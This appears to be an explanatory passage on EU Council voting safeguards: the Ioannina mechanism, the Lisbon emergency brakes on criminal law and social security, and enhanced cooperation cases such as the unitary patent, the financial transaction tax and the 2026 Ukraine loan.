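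Poland received other concessions at the June 2007 summit. The agreed text, quoted in the House of Lords' *Select Committee on European Union Twenty-Ninth Report* (2007), postponed the double majority until November 2014 and let any state ask for a vote under the old rules until March 2017. Until then, opponents could demand further discussion if they made up three quarters of a blocking minority. After that, the threshold would fall to 55%.

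In October, DW reported that Poland's government, under Lech and Jarosław Kaczyński, still wanted the mechanism in a legally binding form and argued that a "reasonable time" for discussion was two years. The final text left "reasonable time" undefined, as it had been in 1994, but Poland got most of what it wanted on the legal form. The text would be a Council decision, which ministers promised in a declaration to the Lisbon Treaty to adopt on the day the treaty was signed, and a protocol would protect it from repeal.

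### Decision 2009/857/EC, article by article

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 13 December 2007* (2009) took effect with the Lisbon Treaty in December 2009. It has seven short articles, of which Articles 1 to 3 covered the period from November 2014 to March 2017.

Under Article 1, the Council had to discuss the issue if members who declared their opposition to an act represented at least three quarters of either the population or the number of states needed for a blocking minority. In practice that meant 26.25% of the EU's population or ten states.

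Article 2 required the Council, during the discussion, to do all in its power to reach "a satisfactory solution" to the objectors' concerns. It had to do so within a reasonable time and without affecting obligatory time limits in EU law.

Article 3 required the chair to take any initiative needed to widen agreement, with the Commission's help and in line with the rules of procedure. The other members had to assist.

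Articles 4 to 6, which have applied since April 2017, repeat these provisions almost word for word but lower the trigger to 55%. According to the preamble, the decision's purpose is a smooth transition to the new voting system. Yet the decision has no expiry date, and the trigger became easier to reach once the transition was over.

The duty is vaguer than it was in 1994. Hogg could cite a target of 65 votes, and everyone could tell when the Council had reached it. There is no numerical target today, so the objectors and the majority can disagree indefinitely about whether a solution is satisfactory.

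The length of a "reasonable time" is also unsettled. Antonakakis and colleagues cite German researchers who put it at around three months. The proviso on legal deadlines sets a firm limit in some cases. At second reading of an ordinary law, the Council has three months to respond to Parliament's amendments, and it must adopt its position on the annual budget by 1 October. First reading, where the Council usually settles its position, has no deadline, so a minority can gain the most time there.

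Protocol 9 to the Lisbon Treaty makes the decision hard to remove. Without it, 14 of today's 27 states could abolish the mechanism, because the Council can normally change its internal rules by a simple majority. The protocol requires the European Council to deliberate, acting by consensus, before ministers examine any draft that would amend or repeal the decision, or weaken it indirectly by changing another law. González Saquero finds it unclear whether the European Council's role is more than advisory. If the leaders must agree first, one head of government can block any such change.

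### Who can trigger it in 2026

States can trigger the mechanism by meeting either a population threshold or a threshold for the number of states. For a Commission proposal, the population threshold is 55% of the 35% needed to block, which is 19.25% of the EU's population, or about 87.04 million people in 2026. The other threshold is eight states, because 55% of the 13 needed to block is 7.15. The eight smallest members meet it with only about 3% of the population. When the proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief, five states are enough.

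An ordinary block on population requires at least four states. Whether this condition carries over to the Ioannina trigger matters a lot, because two large states can reach the trigger's 19.25% population threshold by themselves. Antonakakis and colleagues consider the wording unclear and note that 55% of four states, rounded up, would be three.

The text suggests that the four-state condition does not apply to the population trigger. For Commission proposals, Article 4 refers only to the first subparagraph of the treaty's voting rule, which contains the two percentages, while the four-state condition is in the second. González Saquero also reads the population trigger as open to any number of states. On this reading, two states are enough if they meet the population threshold.

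No state can reach the threshold alone, although a 2016 offer to Britain would have let a single non-euro state force a discussion. Germany, with about 83.5 million people, comes closest and needs a partner with roughly 3.5 million. The following pairs fall on either side of the threshold or close to it.

| Pair | Combined population (millions, rounded) | Enough to trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Croatia | 87.4 | Yes |
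| Germany and Lithuania | 86.4 | No |
| France and Romania | 88 | Yes |
| France and the Netherlands | 87 | Too close to call on rounded figures |
| Italy and Poland | 96 | Yes |
| Spain and Poland | 86 | No |

Germany can therefore invoke the mechanism with any one of 19 states, from France down to Croatia. France can also do so with Italy, Spain, Poland or Romania, and Italy with Spain or Poland. Because the Council updates its population figures every year, a pair near the threshold can gain or lose this right without a change in the rule.

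The Mercosur agreement shows that the threshold for demanding further discussion is much lower than the threshold for blocking a decision. The four governments expected to oppose the agreement in January 2026 fell short of a blocking minority, but they represented more than a quarter of the EU's population and could have demanded further discussion. The three states that did not support the gas ban were too few and too small to do even that.

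### Whether the duty is enforceable

Under the Council's Rules of Procedure, the chair must call a vote when a majority asks for one. González Saquero argues that the Ioannina decision modifies this rule so that the vote must wait for a reasonable time. On this reading, the decision is binding law about how the Council deliberates and does not change the treaty's majorities. But the chair must act "in compliance with the Rules of Procedure", which include the majority's right to a vote, so Smith's question of 1994 still has no certain answer.

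Other lawyers disagree with González Saquero. Alan Dashwood and Angus Johnston, two British specialists in EU law, thought the mechanism went beyond procedure and changed the voting system, which only a treaty amendment can do. Paolo Ponzano, an Italian scholar, held that the Court of Justice could check only whether a law had received a qualified majority. On that view, a chair who ignored the objectors might anger them but would face no legal penalty.

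Even on González Saquero's view, the protection is weak. Judges can't easily decide whether ministers did all in their power, or whether a solution was politically satisfactory. He expects them to annul a law only if the Council refused to discuss the matter, or discussed it so briefly that it amounted to refusing. Member states, Parliament and the Commission could bring such a case, but companies and private citizens could not.

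### How much difference it makes

It is difficult to find out how often states have used the version in force since 2014, because the decision doesn't require them to say publicly when they use it. In September 2015 a British MP asked about uses of the original mechanism, what the objectors had wanted and what they had received. The Europe minister, David Lidington, replied that the government kept no central record, according to Parallel Parliament's *EU Law* (2015).

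Counting formal invocations would miss much of the mechanism's effect. González Saquero quotes a member of the House of Lords who had worked in Brussels and could not remember a formal invocation. But the member recalled that a state whose interests were at risk would sometimes tell the chair that the Council was in "Ioannina territory". A short consultation followed, one state usually changed sides, and after about three minutes the measure went ahead.

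This anecdote supports the view that the mechanism is a name for something presidencies do anyway. They prefer broad agreement, and the decision's preamble refers to the Council's existing practice of making every effort to strengthen the legitimacy of majority decisions. González Saquero called the mechanism a diplomatic weapon, and not a very lethal one, but allowed that the lower trigger might prove him wrong. Among the experts who advised the House of Lords in 2008, David Chalmers, a professor of EU law, thought the mechanism's use could become significant from 2017, while Helen Wallace did not.

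Far fewer combinations of votes would pass a proposal if a minority could turn the delay into a block. In a power-index study, Antonakakis and colleagues calculate that, with the 28 members the EU had at the time, a proposal passes in 15.73% of all possible combinations of yes and no votes under the ordinary Lisbon rule. The share would fall to 7.03% if the three-quarters trigger counted as a block, and to 2.19% with the 55% trigger. The latter is close to the 2.03% they find for the voting system that Lisbon replaced, so the reform's gain in efficiency would almost disappear.

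The true drop could be even larger. If each of 28 states votes yes or no at random, seven or fewer vote no in about 0.6% of combinations, so a rule that let any eight states block would have a pass rate of at most that.

These percentages don't predict how many laws would fail, because governments don't vote at random and the Council settles most disagreements before a vote. When Antonakakis and colleagues instead assume that every number of supporters is equally likely, the pass rate falls only from 36.79% to 28.33%. They also leave the mechanism out of their main results, on the grounds that it delays decisions without preventing them. They wrongly add that it does not apply to ordinary legislation, but the decision cites the treaty article on Commission proposals and so covers those too.

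The two documented uses fit the modest view better. In both, Britain was within two votes of a block, had allies and obtained a change it could accept or at least let through. The majority needed to win over only a state or two, and in 1995 France was in a hurry to start paying its farmers. Two states with a fifth of the population are in a much weaker position today, because the majority can comfortably outvote them after hearing them out. Delay would help them most against a majority facing a deadline, but under the decision they cannot hold up a vote past a legal deadline.

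## The Lisbon emergency brakes on criminal law and social security

The Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, gives member states an emergency brake in two fields of ordinary lawmaking. A single government can suspend a draft directive on criminal law (a directive is a law whose aims each state must write into its own legislation) or a draft law on social security for people who move between member states to work. Both rights are in the treaty itself, so they have a firmer legal footing than the Luxembourg compromise. A state can use them alone, whereas it would need allies to use the Ioannina mechanism. No government is known to have used either brake.

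### What governments gave up and what they kept

Until Lisbon, the Council had to act unanimously on criminal law and policing, and the European Parliament could only give its opinion. The House of Lords' *Select Committee on European Union Tenth Report*, from a 2008 inquiry into the new treaty, collected complaints about the results. Jack Straw, the British justice minister, recalled how hard it had been for governments to agree to recognise one another's driving bans. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, described a proposal to stop convicted sex offenders from escaping a ban on working with children by moving abroad. Governments broadly agreed that such a law was important, but they couldn't reach unanimity and the proposal stalled.

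Lisbon moved most of this field to qualified majority voting and gave Parliament an equal say. It also made the resulting laws easier to enforce. Udvarhelyi (2025), in *The scope of eurocrimes and their possible extension*, points out that the Commission can take a state to the Court of Justice for failing to implement a directive, which makes directives stronger than the framework decisions governments had previously adopted on crime. A government could now be outvoted on what its courts must punish, and the Commission could then sue it if it left its criminal code unchanged.

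The emergency brake made it easier for governments to give up control of criminal law. In *The Lisbon Treaty*, Ester Herlin-Karnell, a specialist in EU criminal law, describes it as one of the ways of persuading them to do so. Straw told British MPs that the brake was there to reassure national governments, and that the government hoped nobody would ever have to use it. A member of the House of Lords later recalled this in debate, adding that the reassurance was as much for those who cared about Polish or Romanian criminal law as for the British (Parallel Parliament, *European Union Bill*, 2011).

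The bargain on social security was similar, but Britain was the main negotiator. The British government had named its tax and social security system as one of four "red lines", according to a memorandum in the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Select Committee on Constitution Written Evidence*. Under the old treaty, Britain could veto any measure on social security for migrant workers. It accepted majority voting and got the brake in return, according to the House of Lords European Union Committee.

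Witnesses before that committee disagreed about how much the vetoes had mattered. JUSTICE, a legal charity, called unanimity "inappropriate" for a Union of 27 states. Damian Chalmers, a professor of EU law, thought critics exaggerated the vetoes' effect, because a habit of compromise in the Council's working groups had kept governments from blocking proposals consistently. But he expected Britain to lose influence under the new rules, because other states had listened to British concerns in the "shadow of the British veto" and would have less reason to do so if Britain could stay out.

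### How one state stops a draft criminal law

The procedure is in Articles 82(3) and 83(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which are almost identical. Article 82(3) covers draft directives that set minimum rules on criminal procedure, such as the rights of suspects and victims. Article 83(3) covers directives that define crimes and set penalties. The treaty lists these crimes, which include terrorism, human trafficking, money laundering and corruption. It also allows the EU to require criminal penalties in other fields where it has already harmonised national rules, such as environmental protection, if the penalties are essential to making its policy work.

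A government can use the brake if it considers that the draft would affect "fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system". Its minister then asks for the draft to go to the European Council. The treaty calls this a request but gives nobody the power to refuse it, and the legislative procedure "shall be suspended". The articles set no deadline for the request, so a government can apparently wait until late in the negotiations, when it knows whether it will lose the vote.

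The heads of government then have four months from the suspension to discuss the draft and, if they reach a consensus, send it back to the Council. The suspension then ends and ministers resume work under majority voting. Because the objecting state's leader sits in the European Council, there can be no consensus without that state. It would presumably agree only if the others had offered changes or it had decided to give way. The articles don't require changes to the draft, and they leave open whether the same state could pull the brake again after ministers had resumed work.

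If the leaders disagree, nine or more states can adopt the draft through enhanced cooperation. They must notify Parliament, the Council and the Commission within the same four months, so in practice they would need to organise while their leaders were still talking. The treaty then treats the authorisation as granted. Herlin-Karnell explains that the group doesn't have to submit the usual request to the Commission, and the Council doesn't have to find that enhanced cooperation is a last resort.

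The articles don't cover what happens if the leaders disagree and fewer than nine states want to go ahead. In *A Union of Criminal Law*, Stewart (2024) concludes that the draft is then blocked, since only enhanced cooperation could revive it.

The brake doesn't apply to laws on mutual recognition, under which authorities in one member state carry out judicial decisions made in another, although Herlin-Karnell regards mutual recognition as the main theme of EU criminal law cooperation. One such law is the European Investigation Order of 2014, which lets a court or prosecutor have evidence gathered in another member state. A government that objects to a law like this has to find a blocking minority to stop it.

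### How one state stops a social security law

Article 48 concerns rules that stop people from losing benefits when they work in another member state. For instance, someone who has paid contributions for eight years in Poland and twenty in Spain can combine the two periods to qualify for a pension, and can receive it while living in either country. The brake covers new legislation of this kind, and *Part Three Union Policies and Internal Actions* sets out its terms in the chapter on workers.

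The social security brake has a lower threshold than the criminal law brake, for which a justice ministry has to argue that a directive affects something fundamental. For social security, a government has to declare that the draft would affect "important aspects" of its system, such as its coverage, cost or funding, or that it would upset the system's financial balance. Almost any significant extension of benefits costs money, so a finance ministry could usually argue that the balance is at risk.

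The legislative procedure stops here too, and the European Council again has four months. It can send the draft back to the Council, which ends the suspension. If it instead asks the Commission for a new proposal or takes no action, the treaty deems the original act "not to have been adopted".

| | Criminal law, Articles 82(3) and 83(3) | Social security, Article 48 |
|---|---|---|
| What the state claims | The draft affects "fundamental aspects" of its criminal justice system | The draft affects "important aspects" of its social security system, or the system's financial balance |
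| Immediate effect | The legislative procedure stops | The legislative procedure stops |
| Time for the European Council | Four months | Four months |
| Leaders agree to continue | The draft returns to the Council | The draft returns to the Council |
| Leaders disagree or do nothing | The draft goes no further in the full Council, but nine states can go ahead | The draft fails for everyone |

The difference in the last row makes the social security brake much stronger than the criminal law one. The consolidated treaties published by the European Union (2010) include a declaration on this paragraph of Article 48, which confirms that the European Council acts by consensus. One leader can therefore prevent the draft from going back to the Council, even if all 26 other governments want the law, and the draft fails when the four months run out.

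Article 48 also has no automatic route for states that want to go ahead. They could try the general rules on enhanced cooperation, but would need a fresh proposal from the Commission and authorisation from the Council. They would also find it hard to achieve much, because adding up someone's contributions from two countries requires both to apply the same rules.

The Department for Work and Pensions told the House of Lords European Union Committee that only experience would show how the brake Britain had negotiated would work in practice, but that it believed Britain kept ultimate control over any changes. The committee was satisfied that the brake would work if Britain needed it.

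### Whether anyone can review the claim

Neither procedure requires anyone to check the objecting government's claim. Articles 82 and 83 require only that a member of the Council "considers" that the draft would have the effect described, and Article 48 requires only that it "declares" so.

Udvarhelyi draws on several German scholars to argue that each state judges for itself which parts of its criminal law are fundamental, whether or not other governments or the EU institutions agree. These could include the principle that nobody is punished without guilt, the ban on retroactive punishment, and the idea that criminal law should be a last resort. Öberg (2021), in *Exit, Voice and Consensus*, likewise calls the brake a "powerful discretionary prerogative".

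The procedure's design supports this reading. The treaty sends the dispute to heads of government and gives them four months. They don't have to decide whether the claim is correct. A court would probably take longer, as has happened with the challenges to the gas ban.

The courts arguably have some control over the brake too. EU law obliges member states to cooperate sincerely with the Union and with one another, and Udvarhelyi accepts that a government would breach this duty if it used the brake abusively or without justification. The Commission could then bring infringement proceedings against it. Lisbon also extended the Court of Justice's jurisdiction over criminal law cooperation, which had previously depended on each state's consent.

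These two positions are compatible. Judges could let a government decide what is fundamental to its legal system and still ask whether it was using the brake for an unrelated purpose. Such a case might resemble Britain's conduct in 1982, when it held up farm prices to obtain a deal on its budget contribution. If a government suspended a directive on money laundering and offered to release it in return for regional subsidies, the Commission could reasonably claim abuse. But a careful government would keep the demand private and cite a plausible feature of its criminal code as its reason, and the Commission would struggle to prove abuse.

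A judgment would also come too late to save the procedure. In a criminal law case, nine states could already have gone ahead. In a social security case, the draft would have failed after four months, and the Commission would have to propose the law again even if it won. The prospect of a lawsuit might still discourage governments from abusing the brake.

Courts could be more useful to the state that pulls the brake. If the Council ignored a valid request and adopted the directive anyway, that state could ask the Court to annul it because ministers had broken the treaty's procedure. Britain had no such remedy in 1982, because the Luxembourg compromise wasn't law. No case has yet required the Court to settle any of these points.

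### Veto or exemption

Scholars also disagree about how close the criminal law brake comes to a veto. Udvarhelyi says it is "not a real veto", because the objecting state can't stop the others from adopting the text among themselves. It can only stay out itself, which Herlin-Karnell's term "mini opt-out" describes well. Öberg prefers "quasi-veto" and stresses how strongly the brake protects a national legal system.

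How well the brake works depends on what the objecting government wants. It can always protect its own criminal code, whatever the other states do. But it can stop the law everywhere only if fewer than nine other states are willing to continue, and nine is just a third of the membership.

Even then, the law may be much less useful without the objector. According to Udvarhelyi, one purpose of common criminal rules is to stop offenders from choosing the country where punishment is least likely or mildest. If nine states adopted a directive on money laundering, criminals could still move their business to the other eighteen. The states going ahead would have to decide whether a partial law was better than more negotiation, which gives the objector some leverage even though it has no veto.

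Udvarhelyi also warns of a "multi-speed Europe" with several separate areas of criminal justice. Herlin-Karnell notes that, under the earlier treaties, lawyers generally accepted that states in an enhanced cooperation owed loyalty to the Union as a whole. It is less clear what the state that pulled the brake and stayed outside owes to the group, for instance whether it must avoid undermining the new rules.

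### The record since 2009

No state had used the criminal law brake by 2025, according to Udvarhelyi. No later use is publicly known, nor is any use of the social security brake. This lack of reports is stronger evidence of non-use than it was for the Luxembourg compromise, because a formal use of either brake would be hard to hide. It would halt a procedure in which Parliament was taking part and put the draft before the heads of government.

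Governments had at least twelve chances to try to suspend a directive on crimes and penalties. Udvarhelyi counts eight directives on crimes that the treaty lists, beginning with human trafficking in 2011, and a ninth in 2024 on breaches of EU sanctions. The EU adopted three more to support other policies, on market abuse, fraud against the EU budget and environmental crime. No government used the brake on any of them, even though Udvarhelyi thinks that some go too far. The directives on terrorism (2017) and violence against women (2024), for example, cover acts only distantly related to the crimes in the treaty.

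Udvarhelyi's explanation is that member states share most basic principles of criminal law, so a directive that violated one of them would offend many governments and fail for lack of a majority. This is convincing for principles that every state would defend, such as the ban on retroactive punishment, but less so for features that only a few countries have, where a state might well be alone in objecting.

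Careful drafting has removed the problem for some of these features. For example, some states reject the idea that a company can commit a crime, because they think only a person can be guilty. Most of the directives require penalties for companies but let each state choose whether these are criminal, civil or administrative. A government with this objection can therefore comply without accepting that companies can commit crimes.

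Udvarhelyi gives several other examples of flexible drafting. The 2011 directive on the sexual abuse of children lets each state decide whether to punish consensual acts between young people of similar age and maturity. The 2013 directive on attacks against computer systems requires criminal penalties only "for cases which are not minor". The directives also require states to punish attempting or assisting an offence, but leave the definitions to national law. For less serious offences they often require only effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties, without fixing a prison term.

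Negotiators who wanted to keep any government from using the brake would probably write clauses like these, but the clauses don't prove that a government threatened to use it. The treaty requires lawmakers to respect differences between legal traditions when they set rules on criminal procedure. A directive's supporters also need a qualified majority, and many governments like flexible wording. Wahl's *Council Conclusions on Future of EU Criminal Law* reports that in June 2024 justice ministers jointly called for "sufficient flexibility" in how states implement EU criminal law. A majority that wants room for national differences will write it into a directive without pressure from a lone objector.

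Threats to use the brake would be harder to trace than formal uses, because a diplomat can mention it in a working party and obtain a change to the text without making a formal request. Udvarhelyi can easily imagine the brake becoming mainly a way to exert political pressure, but names no case.

The best evidence comes from Öberg, who combined theories of how the Council decides with a comprehensive review of the EU criminal laws adopted by 2021. Öberg concludes that majority rule appears to drive decisions in this field more than general agreement does, and describes a tendency to decide "under the shadow of the vote", meaning that ministers negotiate knowing the others could outvote them. If hinting at the brake were enough to stop a directive, its supporters would need everyone's agreement, much as they did before Lisbon. The finding therefore suggests that the brake hasn't brought unanimity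 back, although occasional threats may still have won concessions.

Governments also have an ordinary veto at an earlier stage. The EU can legislate only on crimes listed in Article 83 or where criminal law is needed to enforce another EU policy, and adding a crime to the list requires unanimity. Ministers agreed in November 2022 to add breaches of EU sanctions. The Commission suggested adding hate speech and hate crime in 2021, and Parliament supported the idea, but by 2025 the Council had not decided and the subject had dropped off the agenda. Because of this veto, some of the most divisive subjects never reach a draft directive that a state could suspend.

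### How the British, Irish and Danish opt-outs reduced the need

Britain and Ireland, whose common law traditions set them apart from most of the continent, had less need of the criminal law brake because a protocol to the treaties exempted them from all EU measures on justice and home affairs unless they chose to join. The House of Lords European Union Committee explains that they had three months from the publication of a proposal to decide. If they stayed out, the other members could adopt the law without them, and they could still apply to join it later.

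The brake mattered to governments with an opt-in, such as Britain's, only after they had joined the negotiations. Opting in was irreversible, so a government that joined early could be outvoted on a text that had since changed a great deal. Steve Peers, a law professor who gave evidence to the committee, warned of this risk. The brake gave Britain a second chance to protect itself then, provided the changes affected something fundamental.

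The emergency brake also guarded against legal uncertainty. Peers doubted that the British opt-out covered criminal penalties attached to other EU policies, because Britain couldn't opt out of the policies themselves. The committee thought the opt-out did cover these penalties, but found that the emergency brake would apply even if it did not.

The opt-out could even bring influence. Britain at first stayed out of Rome I, a regulation on which country's law applies to a contract, because of one serious objection. It still took part in the negotiations, and the other governments had a reason to meet its concerns because they wanted the country with the largest financial markets to join. By 2008 the committee thought that Britain would probably opt in. Diana Wallis, a British member of the European Parliament, warned that "you can pull that trick once" and pointed out that Britain had had no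 vote and a much weaker negotiating position.

Staying out also had disadvantages for Britain. If it refused to accept an amendment to a law it had already joined, and this made the law unworkable for the others, the Council could press it to accept by qualified majority. If Britain still refused, the existing law would stop applying to it. Elspeth Guild, another law professor, saw a disadvantage for the Union too. Guild argued that a law a government couldn't agree to probably caused it real difficulty, and that it was better to keep negotiating than to leave that country behind.

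Denmark's exemption is broader. *The Danish opt-out* (Verdoner, 2025) describes how the country has stayed outside the EU criminal law developed since Lisbon, so its government has no reason to suspend a directive that wouldn't bind it. Britain has since left the EU, and Ireland still decides case by case whether to take part. The other 25 members have no general right to stay out, and the brake is their only individual protection once a directive has been proposed.

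None of these opt-outs covers Article 48, which belongs to the treaty's rules on free movement. Without the social security brake, Britain would have had no way of its own to avoid being outvoted there, which helps explain why it made the brake a red line. But the brake works only against new drafts, so Britain could not use it to change the existing rules on benefits for workers from other member states. When David Cameron wanted to restrict those benefits, he had to negotiate a different sort of brake with the other leaders in 2016.

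## Enhanced cooperation when a minority blocks the whole Union

If one government suspends a draft criminal law, nine others can adopt it among themselves without asking permission. In most other fields, a group that wants to proceed without an objector has to go through the full procedure for enhanced cooperation, in which the states outside the group help decide whether it may start. EU governments have used enhanced cooperation six times since 2010. Five of the projects went ahead, but the sixth, a tax on financial transactions, was never introduced. One of the five, a loan to Ukraine, stalled for two months in 2026 because Hungary blocked it after agreeing to stay out.

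### The conditions for going ahead

The rules for enhanced cooperation are in Article 20 of the Treaty on European Union and Articles 326 to 334 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. At least nine states must take part. They can't use the procedure in fields where only the Union may legislate, such as customs duties.

The group sends its request to the Commission, which can refuse but must give reasons. If the Commission makes a proposal, the European Parliament must consent before the Council decides by qualified majority. The Council may authorise the cooperation only as a last resort, once it has established that the Union as a whole cannot achieve the cooperation's aims within a reasonable period.

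All 27 states vote on the authorisation, so a group of nine cannot approve its own project. A qualified majority requires 15 states, which means at least six governments with no plan to join must vote in favour. A blocking minority can therefore stop the group at this stage.

Only the states taking part in enhanced cooperation vote on its measures. In fields with majority voting, a measure needs the support of 55% of the participating states, representing 65% of those states' population. In fields that require unanimity, every participant has to agree, so any participant can still veto a measure, but outsiders can't. The participants can switch to majority voting among themselves by unanimous decision, except on military and defence matters.

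The resulting laws do not bind the outsiders, and countries that join the EU later do not have to accept them. The participants must respect the outsiders' rights and must not distort competition or put up barriers to trade between member states. Outsiders pay only their share of the EU institutions' administrative costs, unless all 27 governments agree otherwise. They can join the project later if they meet the conditions, and the Commission has four months to respond to a request. In return, Article 327 forbids outsiders to obstruct the project.

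The rule is stricter in foreign policy, where the Council must authorise the group unanimously. A government that would veto a joint decision can therefore also veto a smaller group's attempt to go ahead. No group has used enhanced cooperation in this field.

### The six uses

| Subject | Authorised | States at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country's law governs a cross-border divorce | July 2010 | 14 | Rules apply since June 2012; three more states joined by 2018 |
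| Unitary patent | March 2011 | 25 | First patents in June 2023; Italy joined in 2015 |
| Financial transaction tax | January 2013 | 11 | No tax; Estonia left in 2016 |
| Property of international couples | June 2016 | 18 | Rules apply since January 2019 |
| European Public Prosecutor's Office | 2017, by an automatic route | 20 | At work since June 2021; 24 states by 2024 |
| €90 billion loan to Ukraine | Early 2026 | 24 | First payment in June 2026 |

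The two family law projects were the simplest. When spouses come from different countries, a court has to know which country's law to apply to their divorce. Sweden refused a common rule because its judges might have had to apply foreign laws that made divorce harder. Poland and Hungary later blocked the rules on couples' property, partly out of concern over same-sex partnerships. In both cases the participating states could go ahead without the objectors, since a Spanish court can follow a common rule whether or not a Swedish court does.

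The European Public Prosecutor's Office investigates crimes against the EU budget, such as subsidy fraud and large cross-border VAT fraud, and prosecutes them in national courts. Creating it for the whole Union required unanimity, but the treaty article on the prosecutor has a shortcut like the one for the criminal law brake, except that the states that want to proceed refer the draft to the European Council themselves. Ministers recorded the lack of unanimity in February 2017, the leaders discussed the draft in March, and 16 states announced in April that they would continue. Four more had joined by October, when the 20 states adopted the regulation.

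Absences matter more here than in family law, because the office cannot bring cases in the courts of a country that stays out. A government that tolerates the misuse of EU funds therefore has a strong reason not to join. Changes of government have helped to reduce the number of absences. Poland joined in early 2024, within months of a new government taking office, and Péter Magyar, whose party won the Hungarian election of April 2026, had promised that Hungary would join.

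The Council adopted the EU's ban on Russian gas by an ordinary qualified majority, and the ban binds all 27 states, so it isn't a seventh use of enhanced cooperation. Kiorri's recent survey of ways around the veto, *Passerelles, Article 7, coffee breaks*, nonetheless includes the EU's exit from Russian fossil fuels among its examples of enhanced cooperation.

### The patent, and two blockers who lost in court

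A company that wanted to protect an invention throughout the EU used to need a separate patent in each country, often with its own translation. The Commission proposed a single patent in 2000. The treaty later allowed the Council and Parliament to create one by ordinary majority voting, but it still required unanimity on the choice of languages, and the member states could not agree. The Commission wanted to use English, French and German, the three official languages of the European Patent Office. Spain and Italy objected that this would favour companies from countries where people speak those languages.

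In late 2010 ministers acknowledged that they could not reach unanimity, and twelve states asked for enhanced cooperation. By the time the Council authorised it in March 2011, every member except Spain and Italy had joined. Those two governments then asked the Court of Justice to annul the authorisation.

Spain and Italy mainly argued that the other states had misused the procedure. They said that the treaty gave each state a veto on languages, and that the Council had got around it by excluding the two states that used theirs. In *Spain and Italy v Council*, decided on 16 April 2013, the court disagreed. It held that the treaty does not confine enhanced cooperation to fields with majority voting, and that the Council does not evade the unanimity rule by authorising a group to go ahead after finding that the members cannot all agree.

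Spain and Italy also argued that the Council had given up too soon, so the project was not a last resort. The Court replied that the Council is best placed to judge whether its members are still willing to compromise. Judges check only whether the Council examined the facts carefully and impartially and gave adequate reasons. In this case, ministers had discussed the subject for a decade and had considered many different language arrangements. The Court also rejected the claims that patents belonged to the Union's exclusive powers and that the project would damage the single market.

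The ruling made a long refusal riskier for a blocking state, because the longer it refuses, the more easily the others can show that the Union as a whole cannot agree.

Spain then challenged the two regulations that set up the patent, and lost in court again in May 2015. Italy joined that September, accepting the language terms it had fought. Spain has stayed out. Spanish companies can apply for a unitary patent like anyone else, but it gives no protection in Spain.

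After getting past the two blockers, the supporters still had to wait until June 2023 for the first unitary patents, mainly because the system depended on a new patent court. They created that court by a separate treaty, which each country had to ratify. By September 2024 only 18 had done so, and a new unitary patent covers only the countries that have ratified.

### The transaction tax, and a coalition that could not agree

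In September 2011 the Commission proposed a small tax on financial trades throughout the EU. Britain and Sweden led the opposition. Sweden had tried such a tax in the 1980s, and much of its share trading had moved to London. Tax laws need unanimity, so in January 2013 the Council authorised eleven states, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain, to go ahead among themselves. Together they produced about nine tenths of the euro area's output.

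The Commission's new draft set minimum rates of 0.1% on trades in shares and bonds and 0.01% on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset). The Commission expected the tax to raise €30–35 billion a year. To stop traders from avoiding the tax by moving, the draft would also have taxed a deal made in London if one party was based in a participating state, or if a company based in such a state had issued the shares.

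Britain asked the Court of Justice to annul the authorisation because of this effect on outsiders. The judges dismissed the case in April 2014, reasoning that the authorisation only allowed the eleven to negotiate and did not settle what the tax would look like. Britain could challenge the tax's reach only after the tax itself was adopted.

The eleven never adopted that law. They still needed unanimity among themselves, so each had the veto that Britain and Sweden had lost. They disagreed over whether to exempt government bonds and pension funds, how to treat derivatives, and how to share the revenue. Estonia left in March 2016, leaving ten members, one more than the legal minimum. In 2019 Germany and France backed a much narrower tax on shares in large companies, but Austria rejected it because it left out most of the trading the original was meant to cover. Portugal tried and failed to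 revive the talks during its Council presidency in 2021.

Nearly fourteen years after the authorisation, the group still has no common tax, and France, Italy and Spain each levy their own. Proceeding without the open opponents did not produce agreement, because many supporters liked the idea of a tax more than any particular version of it. The smaller membership also made some supporters more inclined to leave, since business could move to more places outside the group.

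### The Ukraine loan, and an outsider that kept a veto

In December 2025 EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion and lend it to Ukraine for 2026 and 2027. Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia did not want to take part, so the other 24 states planned to make the loan through enhanced cooperation. The Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *Kun 24 EU-lande stiller sig bag Ukraine-lån på topmøde* (2026) that the three would not be liable for the debt or pay interest on it. The Council confirmed in its announcement, published by the EEAS as *Council agrees position on legal framework to provide €90 billion*, that the loan would not change their contributions to the EU budget.

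*EU support for Ukraine for 2026–2027* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), describes the three laws the plan required. The first created the loan and applied to the 24. The second adapted an existing aid programme to pay out the money. The third amended the multiannual financial framework, the seven-year plan that caps EU spending, so that the Union could guarantee the loan with money above those caps (European Parliament, *Amending the multiannual financial framework for the years 2021 to 2027*).

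The EU budget would guarantee repayment to lenders if Ukraine defaulted. But the budget belongs to all 27 states, and changing its seven-year framework requires unanimity. The three states outside the arrangement had no vote on the loan, yet each could stop it by refusing to approve the guarantee. The December agreement depended on their promise not to block it.

Parliament approved all three laws on 11 February 2026. Twelve days later Hungary blocked the budget amendment in the Council, while the other two laws passed. The February edition of the briefing, EPRS (2026), says that Slovakia also blocked the amendment, but the March edition names only Hungary.

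Hungary and Slovakia had fallen out with Ukraine because deliveries of Russian oil to both countries stopped in January after a pipeline was damaged, according to Michigan Public's *EU approves a $106 billion loan package to help Ukraine* (2026). They held up a new round of sanctions on Russia at the same time. Hungary already had the exemption it wanted from the loan, and used its remaining vote as leverage in the oil dispute.

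Thu Nguyen of the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin research institute, told Kiorri that this was probably the first time a member state had vetoed a decision after agreeing not to. Hungary had also used earlier vetoes as leverage for unrelated aims, but the other members could at least treat a concession as settling the matter. This time the loan remained blocked even after they had made the concession.

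The 24 might have been able to invoke Article 327 against Hungary, which was plainly impeding a project it had chosen not to join. Hungary could have replied that the budget amendment was a separate law on which the treaty gave it a full vote, and that the leaders' agreement in December was political. No court decided the question, and a lawsuit was unlikely to produce money for Ukraine that spring.

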